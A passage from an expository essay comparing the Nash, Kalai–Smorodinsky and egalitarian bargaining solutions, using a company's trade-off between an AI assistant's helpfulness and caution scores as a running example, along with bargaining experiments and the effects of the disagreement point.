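No rule can satisfy both independence and individual monotonicity along with the other three axioms. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* proposes a compromise that gives each bargainer at least the smaller of its payoffs under the two rules. For the capped assistant, this would allow any policy on the frontier between (5, 2.5) and (6.67, 1.67). That rules out the extremes, but the company must still choose a policy within this range.

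### Options that nobody would choose

Reversing the capped example gives an objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The company starts with the capped set of policies and chooses (6.67, 1.67). It then adds the strict policies that score above 2.5 on caution. Neither rule selects any of them, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (5, 2.5), which lowers the helpfulness score by 1.67 points. Whoever draws up the list of policies can therefore influence the result by including an extreme one. A team that wanted a more cautious assistant might propose a policy of refusing every doubtful request, even if it didn't expect the company to adopt it.

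The usual definition of the ideal point limits this tactic, because it counts only outcomes that leave the other bargainer no worse off than d. A policy of deliberately misleading everyone who asks a doubtful question might score very high on caution, but it would not raise caution's best case if it put helpfulness below its disagreement level. Some versions of the rule drop this restriction. Another reply is that an extreme policy is sometimes informative. If the company could make the assistant twice as cautious as it had thought, a representative of caution might reasonably ask for more.

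That reply works only if the company has measured the best cases properly, which the Nash solution doesn't require. With a convex feasible set, the company can check a candidate for the Nash solution by comparing percentages for small changes around it. To find equal fractions, it also has to know how high each score could go at the far ends of the frontier, where it doesn't intend to operate. An error in either best case shifts the policy it chooses.

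Lahiri (1989), in *Redundancy of Additional Alternatives and Solutions to Bargaining Problems*, proposes an axiom meant as a compromise between accepting independence, which ignores the extra options, and rejecting it outright. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies a weaker version of the axiom, and the Nash solution satisfies neither version.

Like the Nash solution, the rule can give a different answer when a scale is changed nonlinearly. Replacing the original caution scores with their square roots moves the rule's choice from (5, 2.5) to (6.18, 1.91), measured on the original scale. This is a smaller shift than the Nash solution makes.

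### When the common fraction is small

Chen and Hooker object that one side's gains may reduce the others' gains so much that the common fraction stays very small, although much larger gains are possible. In their extreme case, one bargainer can gain only if the others gain nothing, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves everyone at the disagreement point.

With two bargainers and lotteries this can't happen, because a coin toss between their best outcomes gives each at least half of its largest possible gain. The objection applies if the company won't use lotteries, perhaps because it wants to treat identical requests the same way. Suppose it has only four policies, with helpfulness and caution scores of (10, 0), (9, 0.4), (1, 0.5) and (0, 5). The policy at (1, 0.5) gives each score a tenth of its largest possible gain, and no other policy gives both scores that much. The rule therefore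 picks it over (9, 0.4), which gives helpfulness 90 per cent of its largest possible gain and caution 8 per cent. Most people would surely choose (9, 0.4), which also has the largest product of gains.

A different version of the objection applies even with lotteries. Suppose the frontier is straight, and helpfulness could gain up to 100 units while caution could gain only one comparable unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give up 50 units of helpfulness for half a unit of caution. But the Nash solution would do the same, since both rules are scale invariant.

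Chen and Hooker also note that the rule has no parameter for trading equality against total gain. Whether one objective deserves more weight than the other is a separate question. The company might want helpfulness to get twice as large a fraction of its possible gain as caution, which would mean choosing (6.67, 1.67) in the assistant example. Kıbrıs mentions a class of asymmetric versions of the rule by Dubra (2001), so it is possible to drop symmetry and keep the general approach. Someone would still have to justify the chosen ratio, as with the exponents in the weighted Nash solution.

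### Three or more objectives

The rule has a more serious problem with more than two bargainers. Roth showed that the point of equal fractions can then be inefficient, and that no other rule can keep all the properties that made this one attractive.

Suppose the company adds speed as a third objective, again with scores from 0 to 1 and disagreement at zero. It has two policies, scoring (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), with speed listed last. It can also use lotteries over these policies and disagreement. In every such lottery, the speed score equals the sum of the helpfulness and caution scores. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so the rule requires all three scores to be equal, which is possible only if they are all zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is therefore disagreement, even though a coin toss between the two policies would give (0.5, 0.5, 1).

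The company could avoid the worst of this by deliberately slowing the assistant down. It could then reach (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but this wastes half of the possible speed without making the assistant any more helpful or cautious. With two bargainers the problem can't arise, because a bargainer with something to spare can always give some of it up through a lottery that benefits the other.

Roth's proof shows why choosing an efficient point whenever the line misses the frontier can't preserve monotonicity. In the example, every efficient outcome gives speed a score of 1, so any Pareto-optimal rule must give it that score. Now suppose the company's options expand to include every combination in which each score is between 0 and 1 and the three scores add up to at most 2. The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1), and all the old options remain. This larger set is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality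 require a score of 2/3 for each objective. Speed falls from 1 to 2/3, which violates restricted monotonicity. Roth extends the argument to any number of bargainers greater than two and concludes that no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together.

The best-known repair gives up part of monotonicity. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, characterises a rule that measures each gain as a fraction of the largest possible one, then makes the smallest fraction as large as it can, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's example, the rule picks (0.5, 0.5, 1) from the smaller set, where no objective can gain more without another losing. From the larger set it gives 2/3 to each, so the expansion raises helpfulness and caution from 0.5 to 2/3 but lowers speed from 1 to 2/3.

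Imai keeps individual monotonicity only for certain comparable pairs of problems, and he also needs a form of independence that applies when the ideal point stays the same. His repaired rule therefore depends partly on the kind of axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted to replace. It can also produce the result they criticized in Nash's solution, where a bargainer ends up with less after the options improve, even though that bargainer's best possible outcome hasn't changed.

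*The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to engineering and machine-learning problems with up to nine objectives. When the line of equal fractions misses the frontier, Binois and colleagues use the efficient point that maximizes the smallest fraction. This is a workable way to find a balanced compromise, but the two-bargainer theorem does not support it for so many objectives.

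Roth's result also applies to the Nash solution. In Roth's example, it too gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) from the smaller set and 2/3 to each objective from the larger one, so speed loses just as much. But Nash never claimed monotonicity, and Roth notes that Nash's theorem extends easily to any number of bargainers. A company that expects to add a third objective later therefore has less reason to choose equal fractions for monotonicity, since it would lose that guarantee when it added the objective.

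## The case for the egalitarian solution: equal gains on a common scale

The monotonicity condition behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prevents new options from lowering caution's score only if helpfulness's best case stays the same. Better technology will often raise that best case, and the condition then allows caution's score to fall. In his 1977 paper, Kalai imposed a stronger condition, now known as strong monotonicity, which requires that neither bargainer end up with less when new options appear and d doesn't move. A company whose rule satisfied this condition could promise its helpfulness and caution teams that no new option would lower either team's score.

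### From strong monotonicity to equal gains

In its simplest form, Kalai's theorem concerns symmetric rules that never choose an outcome when another feasible one is better for both bargainers. The egalitarian solution is the only such rule that is strongly monotonic. The proof again assumes that bargainers can throw away utility down to the level of d, and that moving the zero of either scale makes no difference.

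1. Set the zeros so that d is (0, 0), and let (k, k) be the egalitarian solution of the real feasible set S.

2. Let T be the square with corners (0, 0), (k, 0), (k, k) and (0, k). Since T is symmetric, the rule must give both bargainers the same utility. At any equal pair below (k, k) both could do better, so the rule chooses (k, k).

3. S contains all of T. By strong monotonicity, neither bargainer can get less than k from S.

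4. Usually (k, k) is the only point of S that gives both bargainers at least k, so the rule must choose it. The exception is a set in which one bargainer can go above k at no cost to the other. We can then enlarge S very slightly, so that going higher does have a cost. The larger set has an egalitarian solution (k′, k′), with k′ barely above k, and the rule must choose it. By strong monotonicity, neither bargainer can get more than k′ from S. Since k′ can be as close to k as we like, the rule chooses (k, k) from S too.

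The egalitarian solution satisfies the condition, because new options can only extend the stretch of the equal-gains line that lies inside the feasible set.

Kalai's paper covers a wider family, the proportional solutions, in which one bargainer's gain is a fixed multiple of the other's. If the company wanted helpfulness to gain twice as much as caution, the assistant's scores would be (5, 2.5). Saglam describes the egalitarian solution as the first and best-known member of this family, and says that the philosopher John Rawls recommended it in 1971. But Rawls compared how well off people are, not how much they gain from an agreement. Kalai's result for the whole family also assumes continuity, meaning that a slight change in the feasible set never makes the outcome jump. Carvalho shows that the other axioms imply continuity, except for feasible sets with an edge along which one bargainer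 can lose without the other gaining.

### Why scale invariance has to go

To see the conflict, suppose the company in the assistant example at first faces a second limit, 2·u1 + u2 ≤ 10, in addition to u1 + 2·u2 ≤ 10. The two limits together make the feasible set symmetric, with a corner at (3.33, 3.33) that is the solution under all three rules.

The company then removes the second limit, which restores the original example. The only feasible pair that gives both scores at least 3.33 is still (3.33, 3.33), so a strongly monotonic rule must still select it. But Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance together require (5, 2.5), so caution would fall from 3.33 to 2.5 even though the company's options had expanded. A symmetric rule that avoids outcomes both bargainers could improve on therefore can't be both scale invariant and strongly monotonic. The Kalai–Smorodinsky condition permits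 this drop in caution because the best case for helpfulness has risen from 5 to 10.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the company gains nothing from removing the limit under the egalitarian solution, since every new option that would raise helpfulness would lower caution. A supporter of the Nash solution would point out that moving to (5, 2.5) raises one score by 50 per cent and lowers the other by only 25 per cent. Strong monotonicity in effect gives each side a veto over improvements that mostly benefit the other. That may suit two ministries that need a reason to keep cooperating, but it is less obviously right for a company that wants a good assistant.

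### Reaching agreement in stages

Kalai also derived the proportional solutions from a condition called step-by-step negotiation. Suppose the bargainers first agree on an outcome from a smaller set, then bargain over the full set with that outcome as the new d. The condition requires the final result to be the same as if they had bargained over the full set from the start.

For example, the company might begin with a limited trial in which it can achieve any nonnegative scores with u1 + u2 ≤ 2. All three rules choose (1, 1). If this becomes the new d, the gains still available on the full frontier satisfy g1 + 2·g2 = 7. The egalitarian solution adds 2.33 to each score and arrives at (3.33, 3.33), just as it would have without the trial. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions add 3.5 to helpfulness and 1.75 to caution, arriving at (4.5, 2.75) instead of the (5, 2.5) they would have chosen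 without the trial. The caution team would therefore have a reason to ask for a trial, and the helpfulness team a reason to oppose it.

Step-by-step negotiation implies strong monotonicity, provided that nobody gets less than the disagreement point d. When the feasible set grows, we can treat the old agreement as the result of a first stage and use it as the disagreement point for the second, so neither bargainer falls below it. Step-by-step negotiation requires the second stage to end where direct bargaining over the larger set would have ended, so neither bargainer loses when the set grows. This argument applies to successive stages of one decision, not to separate bargains over independent issues.

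### What equal gains cost

When the company doubles the caution scores, the egalitarian solution moves from (3.33, 3.33) to the policy that scored (5, 2.5) in the old units. The assistant becomes less cautious only because the company now measures caution in smaller units.

The result is more troubling if the caution scores double because every refusal now prevents twice as much harm, a change that does not affect the Nash solution. A weighted sum with fixed weights would then favour caution more, but the egalitarian solution moves towards fewer refusals, since caution now needs fewer of them to match helpfulness. One can defend this adjustment between people, because someone who benefits little from each dollar may need more dollars to end up as well off as everyone else. But an objective doesn't suffer from lagging behind, and it is hard to see why the company should answer more dangerous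 requests when refusing them has become more valuable.

Insisting on equality can also waste gains in one objective that would not reduce the other. If the company can't use policies that score above 2.5 on caution, the egalitarian solution is (2.5, 2.5), even though the policy at (5, 2.5) is equally cautious and twice as helpful. The Nash solution is (5, 2.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (6.67, 1.67) but stays on the frontier.

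The usual repair is a lexicographic rule like Imai's, but with gains in place of fractions. It makes the smaller gain as large as possible, and then the other. With the cap in place, no policy gives both scores more than 2.5, so the rule picks (5, 2.5), the best policy that gives both at least that much. If the company later lifts the cap, the smaller gain can rise to 3.33, and the rule moves to (3.33, 3.33). Helpfulness loses a third of its score even though the company has more options, so the repaired rule is not strongly monotonic.

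No rule can be both fully Pareto-optimal and strongly monotonic. Suppose the company could combine any helpfulness score up to 8 with any caution score up to 1. A fully Pareto-optimal rule would have to choose (8, 1). If the limits were 2 and 4 instead, it would have to choose (2, 4). The assistant's original feasible set contains both of these sets, so a rule that is also strongly monotonic would have to give helpfulness at least 8 and caution at least 4 there, but no feasible point does.

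For the company, the repaired rule seems better. It would be strange to withhold help that could be given without any loss of caution, just so that a later change of options can't reduce it. But the repair also removes the main argument for the egalitarian solution, the guarantee that neither side will lose from new options. That leaves the view that the objective with the smaller gain should have priority, which needs its own defence.

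### When two objectives share a unit

The egalitarian solution also needs comparable utilities, and *Disagreement point monotonicity* points out that anyone who accepts the solution has to accept such comparisons, openly or not. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split over this at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume that utilities are numbers whose units carry no meaning, while the egalitarian solution assumes that they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

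Some objectives share a unit. If two safety programmes both save lives, a life saved by either can count the same. Money is less straightforward. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, suggest that one dollar might mean more to a destitute person than a million would to a billionaire.

Error rates raise a similar problem. The company could count how many harmless requests per thousand the assistant wrongly refuses and how many dangerous ones it wrongly answers, then require equal reductions in both rates. But one answer that helps a poisoner may do more damage than hundreds of needless refusals. A shared unit justifies equal gains only if the company also thinks that a unit matters equally on both sides.

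The helpfulness and caution scores in the assistant example don't share a unit. The company could still ask its staff, or the public, how much helpfulness they would give up for a point of caution. If the answer is two points, the company can double the caution scores and then equalise gains, which again gives (5, 2.5). A proportional solution that fixes the gains at two to one on the original scales gives the same result, so choosing the proportions is the same decision as choosing the units.

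The company could also use an exchange rate like this to weight the two gains and maximise their sum instead of equalising them. The case for the egalitarian solution therefore requires both that the gains are comparable and that a smaller gain for one objective is a reason to favour it. The second premise is plausible when the objectives stand for different groups of people, such as users who need answers and people whom a dangerous answer might hurt. It is less plausible when both objectives benefit the same people, who would presumably care about the overall benefit.

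### Normalising the scales

If nobody can supply an exchange rate, the company might normalise the scores, commonly by setting each objective's disagreement level to 0 and its largest possible gain to 1. In the assistant example, a gain of 10 points in helpfulness and a gain of 5 points in caution would each count as 1. Equal gains on these scales are equal fractions of the largest possible gains, so the egalitarian solution becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

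Normalising still compares the two objectives, because it treats the best case for caution as worth exactly as much as the best case for helpfulness, even if one objective has far more at stake. It also makes the units depend on the feasible set. When the company removed the second limit earlier, the best case for helpfulness rose from 5 to 10, so each point of helpfulness would lose half its value on a normalised scale. The assistant would then need more points of helpfulness to match a given gain in caution. Caution can therefore lose when the options expand, even though the rule equalises normalised gains.

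The company could prevent this by normalising once, perhaps when it launches the assistant, and keeping the same units afterwards. The rule would then be strongly monotonic. The drawback is that what counts as a fair exchange would always reflect what was technically possible at launch.

### The scale on which equality and total gain agree

Equalising gains and maximising total gain usually lead to different outcomes. In the earlier budget example, maximising total gain gives the first objective 75 per cent of the money, compared with 62 per cent under equal gains and 67 per cent under the Nash solution. If we rescaled the units suitably, equalising gains and maximising total gain would both select the Nash solution.

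Nydegger and Owen state without proof that, in general, only one rescaling lets an outcome satisfy both criteria, and that this outcome is the Nash solution. Changing both units by the same factor makes no difference, so only their ratio matters. The proof for two bargainers has two parts.

First, suppose we measure each bargainer's gain in units of its gain at the Nash point, so that both gains there are 1. We saw in the proof of Nash's theorem that no feasible pair of gains in these units adds up to more than 2. The Nash point therefore gives equal gains and the greatest total gain, although other points may tie with it for the greatest total.

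Now suppose that some choice of units makes both gains equal to h at an outcome with the greatest total gain. Any feasible pair of gains v1 and v2, neither of them negative, then satisfies v1 + v2 ≤ 2h. Two numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal, so

v1 × v2 ≤ h²

The outcome with equal gains therefore has the largest product of gains, which makes it the Nash solution. Because the Nash solution is unique, its gains determine the ratio between the two units.

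Textbooks often say that scale-invariant rules don't compare utilities between people, a claim that INET questions. This result partly supports that doubt, because the Nash solution implies an exchange rate. In the assistant example, the rate is two points of helpfulness for one of caution. But the rate comes from the frontier, not from anyone's judgement about how much caution matters. If the frontier changed to u1 + 3·u2 = 10, the implied rate would become three to one. The company can use the Nash solution without deciding how much each score matters relative to the other, but it can't treat the implied rate as evidence of their relative importance.

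### How people divide money and chips

Nydegger and Owen also tested whether people follow the axioms. They seated 30 pairs of male undergraduates face to face and let each pair negotiate. Ten pairs could split a dollar however they liked. Another ten also split a dollar, but one member couldn't take more than 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to one member and one cent to the other. Any pair that didn't agree got nothing from the bargaining.

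Every pair chose equal gains in money. The twenty pairs dividing a dollar split it equally, with or without the cap on one member's share. This is consistent with independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped member 37.5 cents. For the chips, scale invariance requires 30 each, worth 60 cents to one member and 30 cents to the other, but all ten pairs chose 20 and 40 chips, which gave both members 40 cents.

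Nydegger and Owen treated money as utility, which is questionable because people differ in their attitudes to risk. Roth and Malouf removed this difficulty in a 1979 experiment, which they review in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Subjects bargained anonymously through computer terminals over lottery tickets. Someone with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize, and otherwise got nothing. Under the standard theory of utility, this chance measures the bargainer's utility whatever their attitude to risk, and a larger prize only changes the scale.

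When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, scale invariance still required an equal split of the tickets. Equal expected winnings required giving 75 per cent of them to the person with the smaller prize. Among the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, that person received on average 35 percentage points more of the tickets than the other. Among the eight pairs who knew only their own prizes, that person received on average 2.5 points less. So scale invariance failed when people could compare their prizes, but seemed to hold when they couldn't.

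A simpler explanation was that people who didn't know each other's prizes just split the tickets equally. Roth and Malouf tested this by making the change of scale visible in the chips being divided. In some games, the first player could have up to 150 chips and the second up to 75, and the first gave up two chips for each extra chip the second received. Under scale invariance, the first player would receive 37.5 more chips than the second. When players knew only the value of their own chips, the average difference was between about 2 and 7 chips. When both knew that one player's chips were worth three times as much as the other's, most agreements fell between equal chips and equal money. People seem to have compared whatever quantities they could both see.

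They rarely insisted on equality when it was wasteful, though. In one lottery game, one player could have up to a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other up to 30 per cent, and raising one player's chance did not lower the other's. Seventeen of 19 pairs chose 60 and 30, as the lexicographic repair would, and only one chose 30 each.

Navarro and Veszteg's *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020) reports a later test in which pairs drawn from 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo divided 150 virtual hens whose eggs earned them real money. If one participant's hens laid twice as many eggs, that participant typically got 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same. Across 12 versions of the game, the results contradicted scale invariance but supported both independence and individual monotonicity. The egalitarian solution likewise violates scale invariance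 and satisfies the other two axioms.

However, many participants equalised final payoffs instead of gains over disagreement. In one version, disagreement would have earned one participant 180 units of money and the other 30. Equal gains would give them 200 and 50. The most common agreement was 100 each, although the first participant could have earned 80 more by walking away. Across all agreements in the experiment, the closest rule on average equalises payoffs unless this leaves someone below their disagreement payoff, in which case that person gets exactly that payoff. The egalitarian solution came second. The evidence therefore supports a preference for equality on a visible scale more clearly than it supports Kalai's rule.

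### What experiments can say about a prescription

These experiments show what people did, but the company wants to know what it should do. Nydegger and Owen say that subjects who behave irrationally don't undermine the logic of an axiom. A supporter of scale invariance can also argue that the subjects cared about equality itself, so neither money nor lottery tickets captured their full utility. Roth and Malouf object that a theory can never fail a test if its supporters can reinterpret utilities after the bargaining. Their objection is strong against someone who claims to predict negotiations, but weaker against someone who uses the axiom to give advice, provided the adviser decides what the utilities include before applying the rule.

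The experiments are still relevant if the company has to justify its compromise to other people. Two ministries with budgets in the same currency would probably notice if one gained much more than the other, and might reject an agreement that was fair under a scale-invariant rule. But people in the chip experiments also tended towards equal numbers when they didn't know what the other player's chips were worth. Managers who see helpfulness and caution on two ten-point scales might likewise find equal scores fair without knowing whether a point means the same on both.

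## How the disagreement point changes the answer

All three rules measure gains from the disagreement point, d, so the company can change the compromise by choosing a different d, without altering any policy or score. There is no actual negotiation, so the company can't find d by observing what happens when talks fail. It therefore needs to know how much the compromise depends on d and which choices of d it could defend.

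### Moving d in the assistant example

With d at (0, 0), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (5, 2.5), and the egalitarian solution is (3.33, 3.33). If helpfulness would score 4 even without a compromise, d is (4, 0), and the gains over d on the frontier satisfy g1 + 2·g2 = 6. Their product is largest when g1 = 3 and g2 = 1.5, so the Nash solution is (7, 1.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same point, because it gives each objective half of its largest possible gain, which is 6 for the first and 3 for the second. Equal gains of 2 give an egalitarian solution of (6, 2).

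For any feasible d with no negative scores, the helpfulness score is

Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky: u1 = 5 + d1/2 − d2

Egalitarian: u1 = (10 + 2·d1 − 2·d2) / 3

Raising the fallback score for helpfulness by one point raises the final helpfulness score by half a point under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, and by two-thirds of a point under the egalitarian rule. Raising the fallback score for caution by one point lowers the final helpfulness score by a full point under Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, and by two-thirds of a point under the egalitarian rule. So none of the three rules is the least sensitive to the disagreement point in every direction.

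### Shifts that change nothing

If the disagreement point d moves from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay at (5, 2.5), while the egalitarian solution moves to (4, 3). If d moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) instead, the egalitarian solution does not change, and the other two move to (4.5, 2.75).

The egalitarian solution stays the same when both coordinates of d change by the same amount, whatever the shape of the feasible set. On a graph, this change moves d along a 45-degree line.

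The Nash solution stays the same when d moves along the line through the solution whose slope is the negative of the frontier's slope at that point. In the example, the frontier falls by half a point of caution for each point of helpfulness, so the line rises by half a point. Disagreement points (0, 0) and (2, 1) lie on one such line and both give the solution (5, 2.5). Disagreement points (4, 0) and (6, 1) lie on another and both give (7, 1.5).

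If the frontier has a corner at the solution, many lines qualify, so d can move within a wedge without changing the Nash solution. In the earlier feasible set, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), moving d from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) leaves the Nash solution at (0.75, 0.75) but moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about (0.82, 0.54). An argument about d may therefore not matter much under the Nash solution if one policy clearly stands out as a compromise.

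When the frontier is straight, the same shifts in d leave both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions unchanged. When it is curved, these shifts may change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because moving d changes which outcomes are acceptable to both sides and therefore moves the ideal point. In the earlier budget problem, with utilities x and √(1 − x), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first objective 62 per cent of the money when d is (0, 0). If d moves halfway towards that solution, the share rises to 64 per cent. The Nash solution gives the first objective 67 per cent, and this share stays the same if d moves halfway towards the Nash solution.

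### Which options count towards the ideal point

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also requires choosing whether to calculate the ideal point only from outcomes that leave the other bargainer no worse off than at d, as is usual. With this restriction and d at (4, 0), caution's best case is 3, because any higher caution score would push helpfulness below 4. If the company counts all options, caution's best case is 5, and the line runs from (4, 0) to (10, 5). It meets the frontier at about (6.25, 1.88) instead of (7, 1.5).

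The wider definition counts in caution's favour policies that would leave helpfulness below its fallback. It also removes the guarantee that each objective gets at least half of what it could gain. Helpfulness could gain 6 points without pushing caution below its fallback, but it gets only 2.25, or 37.5 per cent, while caution gets 62.5 per cent of its possible gain. The two definitions agree when d is at (0, 0), so a company could implement either and discover the difference only when it changed d.

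Under the wider definition, the ideal point no longer moves with d, so the solution stays the same whenever d moves along the line to that point, even on a curved frontier. But this advantage doesn't seem a strong enough reason to count outcomes that one side could refuse.

### Candidates for d

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible disagreement points for moral theories, and most of them also make sense for the company. The company could also use a split of resources or the performance of an existing system as its disagreement point. The table shows what the main candidates imply for the assistant.

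| Disagreement point | d | Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Worst score on each objective | (0, 0) | (5, 2.5) | (3.33, 3.33) |
| Even lottery between the two favourite policies | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) |
| Last year's assistant, if it scored (6, 1) | (6, 1) | (7, 1.5) | (6.67, 1.67) |

The choice of disagreement point d changes the result more than the choice of rule does. Under the Nash solution, helpfulness can range from 0 to 7 depending on d.

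### Doing nothing or keeping the current system

Using inaction as d favours whichever objective is already satisfied. It also assumes that the company knows what doing nothing means, and that doing nothing is a fair starting point. If the assistant has not been released, doing nothing means not releasing it, which is the best possible outcome for caution. If the assistant is already on sale with its most permissive policy, doing nothing leaves it at (10, 0), the best possible outcome for helpfulness.

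However, this d doesn't depend on the list of policies, so nobody can shift it by adding a bad one. Another candidate that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention, the option that is best on non-moral grounds, does depend on the list. For the company this might be the cheapest policy, and anyone could then change d by proposing an even cheaper one, however badly it scored on both objectives.

An existing system is easier to defend as the disagreement point when the company could keep using it. The company can measure both scores and promise that neither will fall. Adding new proposals doesn't shift d either. But this choice favours whichever objective the previous designers favoured. If last year's assistant scored (6, 1), the Nash solution is (7, 1.5). If it scored (2, 3), the solution is (3, 3.5). Two companies with the same technology would release very different assistants, and neither could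 justify the difference without defending last year's decision. Baselines in AI training raise the same issue.

### The worst case for each side

The anti-utopia point combines the worst utility each bargainer could get from the available options. In the assistant example this is (0, 0), so the figures for d = (0, 0) can be read as bargaining from the worst case. The point need not be a real outcome, since no single policy has to be worst for both sides. Using it as the disagreement point assumes that a bargainer's worst option is a relevant baseline for measuring its gains.

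When the anti-utopia point is the disagreement point, adding an option that nobody would adopt can change the answer. Suppose someone proposes a policy that answers every dangerous request accurately and gives wrong answers to harmless ones. It scores (−2, 0), which becomes the new anti-utopia point. The Nash solution then moves from (5, 2.5) to (4, 3). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (4.55, 2.73) and the egalitarian solution to (2, 4). Adding this policy makes the assistant less helpful under all three solutions.

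Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar problem for a grant-maker called Abdullah. He is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Listing the all-species score first, his four applications score as follows:

- cash transfers to poor communities: (10, 10)
- leaflets promoting veganism: (20, 0)
- eradicating a disease that mainly affects humans but also harms some animals: (15, 9)
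- migraine research that injects rats with randomly chosen chemicals: (−50, 0)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that Abdullah should choose among the first three exactly as he would if the fourth had never arrived.

Suppose Abdullah finds the two theories equally convincing and uses the Nash solution. Without the rat experiment, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and he chooses the disease project because it has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the rat experiment moves that point to (−50, 0). He now chooses cash transfers, which have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. The choice changes because the disease project's 5-point advantage under the all-species theory is a small percentage of the gain when measured from −50. The rat experiment causes the same switch in a weighted sum if Abdullah scales each theory's scores to the same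 range and gives them equal weights.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by taking the worst case over the Pareto frontier only. Every option on the frontier is at least a candidate, so the rat experiment and the policy that scores (−2, 0) no longer affect d.

But this doesn't protect the company from extreme options on the frontier. Suppose a policy of refusing doubtful requests and banning everyone who makes them would score (−10, 5.1). It is slightly more cautious than any other policy, so it is on the frontier, and it lowers the worst case for helpfulness to −10. The Nash solution then moves from (5, 2.5) to (0, 5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (3.25, 3.38). The egalitarian solution moves to about (−4.95, 5.05), which makes the assistant worse than useless for a tiny gain in caution.

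Calculating d from the company's options weakens one of the main arguments for the Nash solution, that rejected options don't affect the outcome. Nash's axiom holds d fixed while options are added or removed, but here a rejected option can change the outcome by changing d. In bargaining between moral theories, a very bad worst case for one theory can even let a rival theory with little credence win.

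### A lottery or a split

The random dictator point is the expected result of a lottery that picks one bargainer, with chances equal to the weights, and adopts its favourite option. With equal weights, the assistant example gives (5, 2.5), which is already on the frontier, so all three rules select it. With a curved frontier, the point lies inside the frontier and the rules can still differ. In the budget problem, where the lottery gives each objective an expected utility of 0.5, the second objective gets 36.9 per cent of the money under the Nash solution, 37.0 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 38.2 per cent under the egalitarian solution. With d at (0, 0), the Nash figure was 33 per cent and the other two were both 38. So the choice of rule matters less here when d is the random dictator point.

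Using this point assumes that the weights are fair chances of getting one's own way, and that each bargainer has a single favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the point isn't well defined if a theory is indifferent between several top options. Suppose no policy can score above 2.5 on caution. Then (0, 2.5) and (5, 2.5) tie for best on caution, but the second scores much higher on helpfulness. If the first counts as caution's favourite, d is (5, 1.25) and the Nash solution is (6.25, 1.88). If the second does, d and the Nash solution are both (7.5, 1.25). A natural way to break the tie is to choose the option that is better for the other side.

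An option can move the random dictator point only if it is one bargainer's favourite. Banning users becomes caution's favourite, so adding it moves d from (5, 2.5) to (0, 2.55) and the Nash solution to (2.45, 3.78). The random dictator point therefore favours a bargainer whose favourite option is very bad for the other, although the shift is smaller than with the anti-utopia point.

The company could divide its resources and let each side use its share, instead of drawing lots for the whole decision. This works only if the resources are divisible and neither side's spending undoes the other's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a donor, James, who is unsure whether to support poverty relief or animal welfare. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it receives, sending it 60 per cent of the budget is worth as much as a 60 per cent chance of sending it everything, so the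 split and the lottery give the same disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. If they are right, a split may be easier to defend to other people, but that can't change the result of the bargaining rules.

With diminishing returns, an equal split and a lottery give different disagreement points. In the budget problem, the split gives utilities of 0.5 and 0.71, while the lottery gives 0.5 each. The split favours the second objective because the first few pounds spent on it do the most good. The split is already on the frontier, so all three rules keep it. Bargaining can improve on a split only if both sides gain by pooling their shares, for example to fund a classifier that helps both teams by distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. Adding a bad option doesn't change this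 disagreement point, because neither side would spend its share on that option.

Bargaining theorists have also studied disagreement points that depend on the available options. Sákovics starts from a function that assigns a disagreement point to every feasible set and derives from it a single agreement, which can be seen as the limit of a series of partial agreements. In a simple example, the company repeatedly treats the lottery's expected result as a new fallback and holds another lottery over what both sides would still accept. In the budget problem, this process ends with about 63 per cent for the first objective.

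### An impasse is not an outside option

When people bargain, "what happens without an agreement" can mean two things. An impasse payoff is what someone gets while the dispute continues, such as strike pay. An outside option is what they could get by leaving the talks for good, such as a job at another firm. Economists have often used outside options as d without asking whether anyone would take them.

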